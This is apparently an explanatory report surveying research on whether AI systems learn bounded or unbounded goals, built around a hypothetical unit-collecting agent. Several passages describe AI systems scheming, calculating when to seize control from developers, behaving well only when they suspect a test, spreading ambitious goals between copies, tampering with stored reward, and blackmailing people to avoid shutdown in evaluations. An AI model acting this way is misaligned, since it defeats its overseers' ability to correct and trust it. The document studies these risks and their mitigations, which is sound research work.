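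"As many as possible" is also a common idea in human text, so a language model could connect its goal to that just as easily. "Enough" sets a limit only if the situation indicates what the units are for. A model that restocks a warehouse can see when the shelves are full, but a model in a bare room with 40 units has no such clue.

### One insatiable want

A capable system may want many things, as people do. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this makes an overall limit unlikely. A diver whose equipment fails will fight for oxygen but stop caring about it once there is enough. The wish to make the world better can never be fully met, so someone with both wants is never fully satisfied. Likewise, an AI system with many wants that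 can be satisfied and one that cannot would still have a use for all the resources it could get.

They add that the more complicated a system's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be fully satisfied. If each of 100 goals has an independent 99% chance of being fully satisfiable, the chance that all of them are is only 37%. But the chances may well not be independent, because the same network learns all the goals. If its architecture limits one, it may well limit the others.

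An insatiable want can also be too weak to affect what the system does. Suppose the unit collector's goal is

min(x, 50) + 0.001x

where x is the number of units it holds. This agent always prefers more units, because each one after the fiftieth still adds 0.001 points. But if collecting a unit costs 0.01 points, it stops at 50, exactly as it would if the second term were missing. Training in rooms of 40 units can't reveal the second term either.

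This restraint lasts only while units are hard to collect. If better tools reduce the points lost in collecting each unit to 0.0001, every further unit is worth collecting, and the agent will take a million if it can. The units after the fiftieth then add about 900 points, 18 times as much as the first 50. A more capable system will probably find many resources easier to acquire, so its behaviour could change from limited to unlimited without any change in its goal.

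The satiable part of the goal still makes the agent more cautious. Suppose it holds 50 units and can try to seize 10,000 more, but will lose everything if it fails. An agent with a purely unlimited goal would try if its chance of success were above 0.5%. The agent with the mixed goal would try only if the chance were above 83%, because it already has most of what it wants. But if the prize were a million units, a 5% chance would be enough for it to try.

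Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes a similar effect in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*. If 90% of a system's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, then once the first part is satisfied, the ambitious part determines what the system does next. The system would act much like a wholly ambitious one, but would be far more reluctant to risk getting caught.

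Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a goal with a clear end point can lead a system to use unlimited resources. A system whose only goal is to paint one car red might keep checking that the car is red, and build ever stronger defences against anyone who might repaint it. Whether it does so also depends on how much it loses by using resources. For example, a unit collector with a limit of 50 might assign a 1% chance to having miscounted and being one unit short. If each recount makes an error ten times less likely, the first recount adds 0.009 points to its expected score and the second adds 0.0009. If each recount also uses resources that reduce the score by 0.001 points, the collector recounts once and stops.

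Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a superintelligent system, which might find many recounts worthwhile. They point out that such a system would still give something up by leaving people their resources, so it would need a reason to. Even a system satisfied with a single galaxy could ruin the Earth, because it would start there.

Some writers argue that any useful AI system must act as though it maximises a utility function, and will therefore want unlimited resources. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a utility function can cover only part of the world, or rank actions as well as outcomes. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any human, yet it never tries to hack its way out of the game. Decision theory can't settle whether training tends to produce systems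 of this kind.

### What selection leaves open

Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model separates the effects of reward from those of inductive bias. It starts from the cognitive patterns, such as motives and habits of thought, that might drive a system's behaviour. Some of these patterns cause actions during training that lead the training process to keep them, and the model predicts that these are the most likely to shape behaviour after training.

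Redwood Research distinguishes three families of motives that can do about equally well in this selection. Fitness-seekers want to score highly, or want something closely related, such as being chosen for deployment. Schemers want something else in the long run and score highly to get it. "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower motives that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

A fitness-seeking collector, a scheming one and a kludge could all clear a room of 40 units. The fitness-seeker would do it for the points, and the schemer to avoid correction until it could pursue its real aim. The kludge might combine an urge to walk towards the nearest unit with an urge to pick up whatever is within reach. Selection doesn't favour one over the others, so the learner's implicit priors determine which one emerges, and therefore what kind of limit the agent has. The kludge, for example, would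 probably carry on past 50 units, but it might not do anything ingenious to find more.

Mallen considers fitness-seeking motives the most notable candidates for unintended desires that take few resources to satisfy. If a system wants a grader to give its work a high score, the developers can award that score. This works better for a score that runs from 0 to 1 than for the unit collector's reward, which has no built-in maximum. A collector that wanted points for their own sake and could edit its own score might enter the largest number the computer can store. Its limit would then be extremely high, although reaching it would use hardly any resources.

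Some training methods may even favour a limit on how much reward a system wants. Many of them restrict how much a single update can change the probability of an action, so beyond some point a higher reward strengthens the action no further. Suppose that point is a reward of 2. A gamble with a 10% chance of 30 points, and nothing otherwise, earns 3 points on average but is reinforced only as much as an average reward of 0.2 would be. An action that always earns 2 points gets ten times as much reinforcement. Redwood Research thinks such a method could plausibly produce a system that stops caring about reward above a certain level. This limit would affect the system's behaviour in training, unlike the unit collector's limit of 50.

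Motives that are limited at the end of training may not stay limited. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a scenario in which one running copy of a system picks up an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because somebody gave it an unusually ambitious task, and passes it to other copies through shared memory files or messages. Wanting a high score on the current task gives a system little reason to preserve that motive, whereas many long-term goals give it a reason to recruit other copies. Long-term goals may therefore spread over time at the expense of limited ones.

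A system with limited motives might also take control by force if that were the most reliable way to get what it wants. Suppose it wants only a certain score and is 95% sure that its developers will keep giving it that score. Seizing control would then be attractive only if its chance of success were above 95%. An extremely capable system might be that confident, especially if it didn't trust the developers' successors. Redwood Research describes its analysis as speculative, and nobody has observed this whole process in a real system.

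Asking AI systems directly what they want has not been very informative so far. Mallen gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a short history question and offered it a choice of payment: a $50 donation to a charity of its choice, with $5 more for good work, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It chose the donation in one trial and declined to choose in the other, and both times it denied having the kind of preferences Mallen was looking for. The denials might be true, or the model might have learned that developers disapprove of such preferences.

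### Characters learned from human text

A language model's implicit priors may come largely from the people and characters in its training text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model learns to simulate many such characters, or personas, while learning to predict text. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this view, training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

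The model can explain emergent misalignment, since a person who secretly inserts security holes into code is probably malicious in other ways. It also explains why the effect disappears if the user explicitly asks for insecure code during training, because writing it is then merely helpful. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a language model on many descriptions of Pangolin, an assistant that answers in German. When they told the language model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on examples of doing so.

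Marks and colleagues do not apply their model to limits on goals, so what follows is an inference from it. If a language model clears rooms of 40 units because a helpful employee would, it may also stop where such an employee would stop. Most people who fetch supplies for a job stop when they have enough, even if nobody has told them to. A persona could therefore give the model a limit that the reward never tested.

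But human characters don't have limits on everything they want. As the example of the diver suggests, people easily get all the oxygen they want, while many would take more money at almost any level of wealth. An AI system that manages investments might therefore take on a persona with a much looser limit than a system that orders stationery would.

Fiction also contains AI characters with unlimited goals. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by naming paperclips, a reference to the thought experiment about an AI system that turns everything into them. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had rewarded this goal, and suggest that the model took it from stories about AI. A system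 that models itself on characters in such stories could acquire an unlimited goal even if nothing in its training rewarded one.

If the persona selection model is right, training could also affect an untested limit through other traits associated with it. Suppose a language model starts out assigning 70% probability to a moderate character and 30% to a greedy one. Both would clear a room of 40 units, but the greedy one is twice as likely to climb over furniture to reach the last unit. If training rewards climbing over furniture, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the greedy character from 30% to 46%, even though the agent never holds more than 40 units. This is another form of inductive bias, because the link between climbing and greed comes from the text the model has read.

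It is unclear how much of a system's behaviour its persona explains. A network that learns Go from scratch has no human characters to draw on, and neither would a unit collector trained from random weights. Marks and colleagues expect language models to have more opportunity to develop goals outside any persona as developers increase later training. Developers substantially increased such training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their persona-based account predicted behaviour less well as a result.

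Even if every persona had limits, the system as a whole might not. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to keep users engaged. It might learn a simple mechanism that switches between personas until it finds one the user likes. The switching would still be directed at engagement, even if none of the personas wanted it. By the same reasoning, a persona might be willing to end a conversation after an hour, but the mechanism could keep replacing such personas with ones that weren't.

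### Language models with a stated target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models respect a target level when they are told about it. They gave the models simple simulated tasks that lasted many steps. Some tasks required the model to keep a quantity close to a target, as a body regulates its temperature, so both too much and too little counted as failures. Others required it to balance several objectives.

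The models often did well at first, and in some runs they did well until the end. In others, they later began to increase a quantity far beyond its target, or to pursue one objective and neglect the rest. Once a model started doing this, it usually didn't recover.

Unlike the unit collector's limit of 50, these targets were stated in the instructions, and the models could overshoot them and sometimes did. The experiment therefore shows how language models tend to handle a limit they know about, not which limit they learn when training never tests one. The early successes suggest that the models understood what a target was, which fits the idea that "enough" is easy for them to represent. The later failures are a reason not to rely on that understanding to restrain a model through a long task. Since models sometimes abandon a limit stated in their instructions, they may be at least as likely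 to abandon one they only learned from human text.

A language model may overshoot a target without having an unlimited goal. If its input includes a long record of its own moves, it may continue a pattern in that record, so a few increases in a row could lead to more increases whatever its goal. Varying the record while keeping the target and the current quantity the same would help separate the two explanations. If the model overshoots only after a run of increases, it is probably continuing the pattern. If it overshoots after any record, an unlimited goal is more likely.

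## Can designers decide which limit is learned?

Designers can choose a limit most directly by training the agent in situations where that limit would restrict what it does. If this is impractical, they can try to influence which goal the agent learns among those consistent with its training, or write the limit into a part of the system that doesn't learn. They can also accept whatever limit the agent has and try to measure it.

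### Making the limit bind

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game that awards ten points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The layout of the training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent could succeed by running right. After finding that their agent ran past the coin when it was elsewhere, the researchers trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and higher percentages helped further.

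Slight variation in training may not be enough. In another of their games, the agent had to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner. The agents did better as this region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. By analogy, the unit collector may learn a limit of 50 better from a few rooms of 400 units than from many rooms of 52.

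A third game comes closer to an untested limit. The agent collects keys and earns points by opening chests, which use up one key each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and the agent never had enough. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent had learned to collect keys but not when to stop, so it routinely gathered all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

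Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Monster Gridworld and showed that longer training episodes prevent it. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. If a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. Shields earn no points, so the agent should collect them only while monsters remain.

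The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present for the first 25 steps, so the agent with the shortest training rarely encountered a situation where shields were useless. In the test, it kept collecting them after the monsters had gone, and it got fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps had seen the monsters disappear, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. Training had to include the situation in which the agent should stop collecting shields, but it could be shorter than the test.

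In Monster Gridworld, an agent that collects useless shields loses time it could spend on apples. But the unit collector loses nothing by taking more than 50 units if its reward is min(x, 50). The designers can change this by subtracting 0.01 points for each unit taken. In a room with 60 units, stopping at 50 then earns 49.5 points and taking everything earns 49.4. In a room with 400, taking everything earns 46, so larger rooms also give a clearer signal.

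### Simulated plenty

Designers often cannot give an AI system enough real resources to test its limit. No company will give a purchasing agent a billion dollars to find out when it stops spending, but a company can simulate the money. A simulation tests the limit only up to the amount simulated, so training in rooms with 10,000 units can teach a limit of 50 units but not a limit of a million.

Even with a limit of 50, the agent must still extrapolate. An agent that stops at 50 in every room of up to 10,000 units could behave differently in a room of a million. This extrapolation is easier than before, because the agent has seen many totals above 50 that earn nothing extra. A ReLU network that has learned a flat value from 50 to 10,000 will probably keep that value flat above 10,000. The designers should also keep training the agent on some large rooms until training ends, since Soligo and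 colleagues' models lost a limit on scope once the training that enforced it stopped.

The agent must also treat the abundance as real. Suppose an agent without a limit finds 5,000 units and suspects a test. It considers simulated units worthless, and it expects that taking more than 50 in a test would lead to retraining that loses it one million units later. Taking all 5,000 is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of a test is below about 0.5%. If it thinks the chance is higher, it stops at 50 and gets the same reward as an agent with the intended limit. Training would correct a less cautious agent that took all 5,000, but that agent might learn only to stop at 50 in simulations.

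Anthropic's researchers encountered a related problem when they trained Claude models on imitations of a safety test. The test puts a model in an ethical dilemma where it can, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

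But training on imitations of the test did not improve the models' results in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Similarly, a unit collector trained in simulated large rooms could learn to stop at 50 only in rooms that resemble the simulation.

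The researchers also wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These were much less like the test than the imitations were, but training on them improved the test results just as much and took only about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did best overall in the audits.

### Written principles

If designers can't train a language model in large rooms, they can describe the limit in text that the model learns from. The text is meant to shape the model's inductive bias, because the limit never constrains the behaviour that training rewards.

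*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles the unit collector's situation. The training data were chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Before using these chats, the researchers trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a text that describes how a model should behave. One copy's spec explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other's by American values.

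Both copies then learned from the same chats, but they generalised differently. The copy with the affordability spec preferred cheaper items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect on models that did not also learn from the cheese chats, so they seem to have shaped how the models generalised from those chats.

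For a language model that collects units, the cheese chats correspond to episodes in rooms that hold 40 units. One model could be given a spec saying that the agent clears each room to fill an order for 50 units, and another a spec saying that it does so because more is always better. If the result carries over, only the first model would stop at 50.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Training on documents about the spec and then on example conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in the language model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. But with enough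 of these conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well as with the documents.

A spec may work better if it includes reasons for its rules. The researchers compared a spec of five rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that added reasons and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but reasons were more effective against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with more rules. A limit of 50 units may therefore be more robust if the spec includes what the units are for. That purpose would also give the agent a reason to take only 30 when the order is for 30.

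Anthropic has tried a similar approach with its constitution, a document that describes the character it wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, and the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In their experiments, improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. That persistence matters for an untested limit because the designers would probably state the limit before they train the agent with rewards.

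These experiments tested values and conduct, but not quantities beyond the training range. A language model may find it easier to extend a preference from cheap cheese to cheap art than to keep count and stop at 50. Pihlakas and colleagues found that models sometimes overshoot a target even when it is in their instructions. Written principles can influence how a model interprets ambiguous training, but designers who rely on them to set a limit are assuming that the model will apply the text to its own actions and keep doing so when more units become available.

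### Inoculation prompting

Designers can also change the instructions that accompany the training examples. In inoculation prompting, they ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model does not show it when nobody asks. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on programs written only to pass the visible tests. The training prompts are changed to request code that works on those tests and fails on other inputs. The model still learns from the same programs, but it is less likely to write such code when given ordinary prompts. Prompts that elicit the behaviour more strongly before training tend to suppress it better when used during training.

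A likely explanation is that a model asked to cheat only has to follow instructions, so it doesn't become more inclined to cheat. This matches the persona selection model's account of insecure code.

The behaviour may remain easy to bring back. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), examines models that were trained to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without this instruction, the models very rarely showed the broader misalignment that training on insecure code usually causes. But the instruction "You are evil" readily brought it out, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even an instruction to write secure code had an effect.

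The unit collector never takes more than fifty units in training, so designers have no example of overshooting to inoculate against. They could still inoculate against greed, which the model might learn from clearing rooms, by adding "In this exercise, take everything you can find" to every training episode. Because the model would be clearing rooms on instruction, training would be less likely to make it greedy. After training, the designers would remove the instruction and rely on whatever limit the model had learned from human text. If an operator later told the model to take everything, it might do so without limit.

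Neither paper tested a limit on an amount. For such a limit, inoculation would depend on the model attributing its behaviour to the instruction and having a suitable limit when the instruction is absent. Supplying the number 50 would require a different instruction.

### A penalty on memory

The text-based methods influence the learner in ways that are hard to predict. In theory, designers could instead write an explicit rule for choosing between explanations that fit the data equally well. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes such a rule for an agent's beliefs about the world.

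One proposed agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its reward. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent plans only for reward within the current episode. Power in the outside world is useless to it, because the operator has already given all the episode's rewards by the time the agent could affect anything outside. The designers write this limit on the goal's scope into the agent's planning program.

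The agent still has to learn where its reward comes from, and its data fit two explanations. The reward could be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. The two numbers have always matched if nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believes the second explanation has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number. The limit on scope would then no longer stop the agent from interfering with the outside world.

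To prevent this, the designers make each world-model's initial probability proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory that the model can use to work out what happens during an episode. Memory between episodes is free. A model that tracks only the room can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. If outside events can affect the reward, the model has to work them out during the episode, which should take more memory. If β is 0.5 and this requires 20 extra memory cells, the initial probability is about a million times lower.

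This preference remains if both models predict the data equally well. The agent plans with only the most probable model, so the less probable one does not influence its actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches one.

The proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption. Under this assumption, any model that predicts the agent's experience accurately enough, but in which the agent can affect its current reward through the outside world, needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. The researchers haven't proved this, but they support it with the intuition that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. They also report that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use increased with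 the size of the environment.

The result also requires the true environment to be among the models that the agent considers, which makes the set of models so large that nobody could run the algorithm. The guarantee applies only eventually, and the researchers have only informal arguments about how the agent behaves before then.

A memory penalty could work for or against a limit on units, depending on when the reward arrives, so designers would have to check each case. Suppose a world-model has to predict the unit collector's reward, and β is 0.5. If the reward arrives at the end of the episode, the model has to store the total. That takes six binary digits if the reward stops rising at 50 and 20 if it stops at one million, so the penalty favours the lower limit by a factor of about 16,000. If the reward arrives one unit at a time, a model with no limit doesn't need to store the total, and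 the penalty favours it over a model with a limit of 50 by a factor of 64.

### The smallest set of constraints

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses a different tie-breaking rule. Its methods try to infer unknown constraints from the behavior of an expert who obeys them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many sets of constraints can account for the same demonstrations. One trivial explanation is that everything the expert didn't do is forbidden. A common solution is to choose the smallest set of constraints that explains what the expert did.

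*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. If cars on a particular road never exceed 100 km/h, even though driving faster would get them there sooner, the road probably has a speed limit.

The method assumes that the learner knows the reward and that the expert usually, but not always, chooses well. It first calculates how likely each possible behaviour would be if the expert had no constraints. It then looks for the constraint that rules out behaviour with the highest total probability without ruling out anything the expert did. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the search as starting with no constraints and repeatedly adding the one that makes the demonstrations most probable.

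Suppose an expert collects units in rooms that hold 60 and always stops at 50. Without a limit, the expert would take more than 50 units 99% of the time, so a limit of 50 makes each demonstration 100 times as probable, and three demonstrations together a million times as probable. If the rooms hold only 40 units, a limit of 50 rules out nothing the expert could have done, so it makes the demonstrations no more probable. The search therefore returns no limit.

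This rule gives a definite answer, but it assumes that a constraint doesn't exist unless the expert's behaviour requires one. That is reasonable for a robot navigating around obstacles, since imaginary obstacles would block useful routes, but it is dangerous for a safety limit that the expert never reached.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, make the opposite choice among the constraints that fit the demonstrations. They describe each demonstration by its average score on a list of features, such as speed or distance from other cars, and treat only the demonstrations and mixtures of them as safe. If the features are the right ones and the demonstrations are safe, everything in this set is safe. They also prove that this is the largest set with that guarantee, because anything outside it would violate some constraints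 that fit the demonstrations.

If the only feature is the number of units, and the demonstrations range from 0 to 40, this method sets the limit at 40. Its agent would leave ten permitted units behind if the true limit were 50, and 999,960 if it were one million. More demonstrations in the same rooms would not raise the limit. The guarantee also covers only the average across episodes, so an agent that took 80 units in half of its episodes and none in the rest would count as safe. Designers who want a limit on each episode would need to include a feature that records whether the agent exceeded it.

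In rooms of 60 where the expert stops at 50, both methods could recover the limit of 50. In rooms of 40, one method infers no limit and the other infers a limit of 40 from the same demonstrations. Designers can get the more cautious answer by choosing the second method, but neither method can find the limit of 50 from demonstrations in rooms of 40.

A learned limit may also fail if the learner represents it as a penalty instead of a prohibition. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who always takes a route worth 9 points instead of a forbidden one worth 10. A penalty of 1.5 points on the forbidden route would explain the expert's choice equally well, because it lowers that route's value to 8.5. If the permitted route is later worth only 8, a learner with the penalty takes the forbidden route, while a learner with the prohibition still avoids it. Similarly, a penalty of 1.5 points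 per unit above 50 would stop the unit collector while units are worth one point each, but not if they are later worth two.

### Limits built into the decision procedure

Designers avoid the tie altogether if learning doesn't determine the limit. An aspiration-based design aims at a target instead of a maximum. In such a design, a learned model can predict what each action will lead to, while a fixed program chooses the actions. The designers write the number 50 into this program, where they can read it later and training doesn't change it.

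The program still depends on the learned predictions. Suppose that above 40 units, the model predicts only 80% of the true total. A program that aims for a predicted total of 50 would then collect 62.5 units. The designers have fixed the limit on the predicted total, but prediction errors beyond the training range can still change the limit on the actual total. The designers also need to define the target carefully, because a 1% chance of 5,000 units has an expected value of 50. A program that aims only for this expected value would rate the gamble the same as 50 units for sure.

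The fixed program also has to control the agent's behaviour. Many agents have a learned policy alongside a network that predicts value, and capping the predictions might not limit the policy. Langosco and colleagues found that these two parts of their CoinRun agent had learned different goals. The value network gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made this wall passable, the policy continued through it all 114 times it got there. Similarly, an agent whose value network is capped at 50 might have a policy that keeps collecting.

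If the whole agent is a single network, there may be no separate place to write the limit. The designers can still add an external gate that locks the store after 50 units. But the gate doesn't change the agent's goal, so an agent whose goal is to get more than 50 would have a reason to look for a way around it.

### Satiation offers

Developers can measure how much an AI system wants and give it that amount if doing so takes few resources, instead of choosing a limit. Mallen proposes a procedure for this in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*. He compares such wants to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can lead people to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

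The developers choose a task like those the system will do in deployment and a neutral outcome, such as no payment. They offer the system a choice between a certain payment S, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a gamble with a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. They adjust S until the system is roughly indifferent between the two. After repeating this for various tasks, they can predict the right payment for a new task. In deployment, they pay the system that amount as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The offers have to be real, so that the system has reason to believe them.

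Suppose developers can cheaply provide up to 1,000 units. An agent with a limit of 50 values a 99% chance of 1,000 units at 49.5 points, so it is indifferent between that gamble and a guaranteed amount S of 49.5 units. An agent with a limit of one million, or no limit, values the gamble at 990 points and is indifferent when S is 990 units. As with other gambles, developers can use these offers to detect a limit of 50, but not to distinguish a limit of one million from no limit.

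The payment also deters an agent with a limit much more than an agent without one. An agent with a limit of 50 that receives 49.5 units for certain would try to seize control only if its chance of success were above 99%. An agent with no limit that receives 990 units, and could get a million by seizing control, would try if its chance of success were above about 0.1%.

Mallen expects the main difficulty to be finding out what the system wants. The system might suspect that the developers don't intend to give it what they offer, or hide a preference because it thinks they would disapprove. It might also treat an artificial lottery differently from its chances of success in a rebellion. The procedure also assumes that the system wants something separate for each task. It wouldn't work if, for example, the system wanted its weights stored permanently, because the developers can't grant that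 in one trial and refuse it in the next.

Mallen's two trials with Claude Opus 4.6 help little here. In one, he accidentally made the certain payment at least as good as the gamble, so the trial could not have measured anything.

Satiation could also make a system less useful, because a system that already has most of what it wants may put less effort into a task. Developers could train it to work hard anyway, but Mallen warns that this might make the system harder to satisfy. For example, the agent that was content with 49.5 units might afterwards want 500, or become impossible to satisfy with a small amount. Developers would have to repeat the offers after this training to find out.
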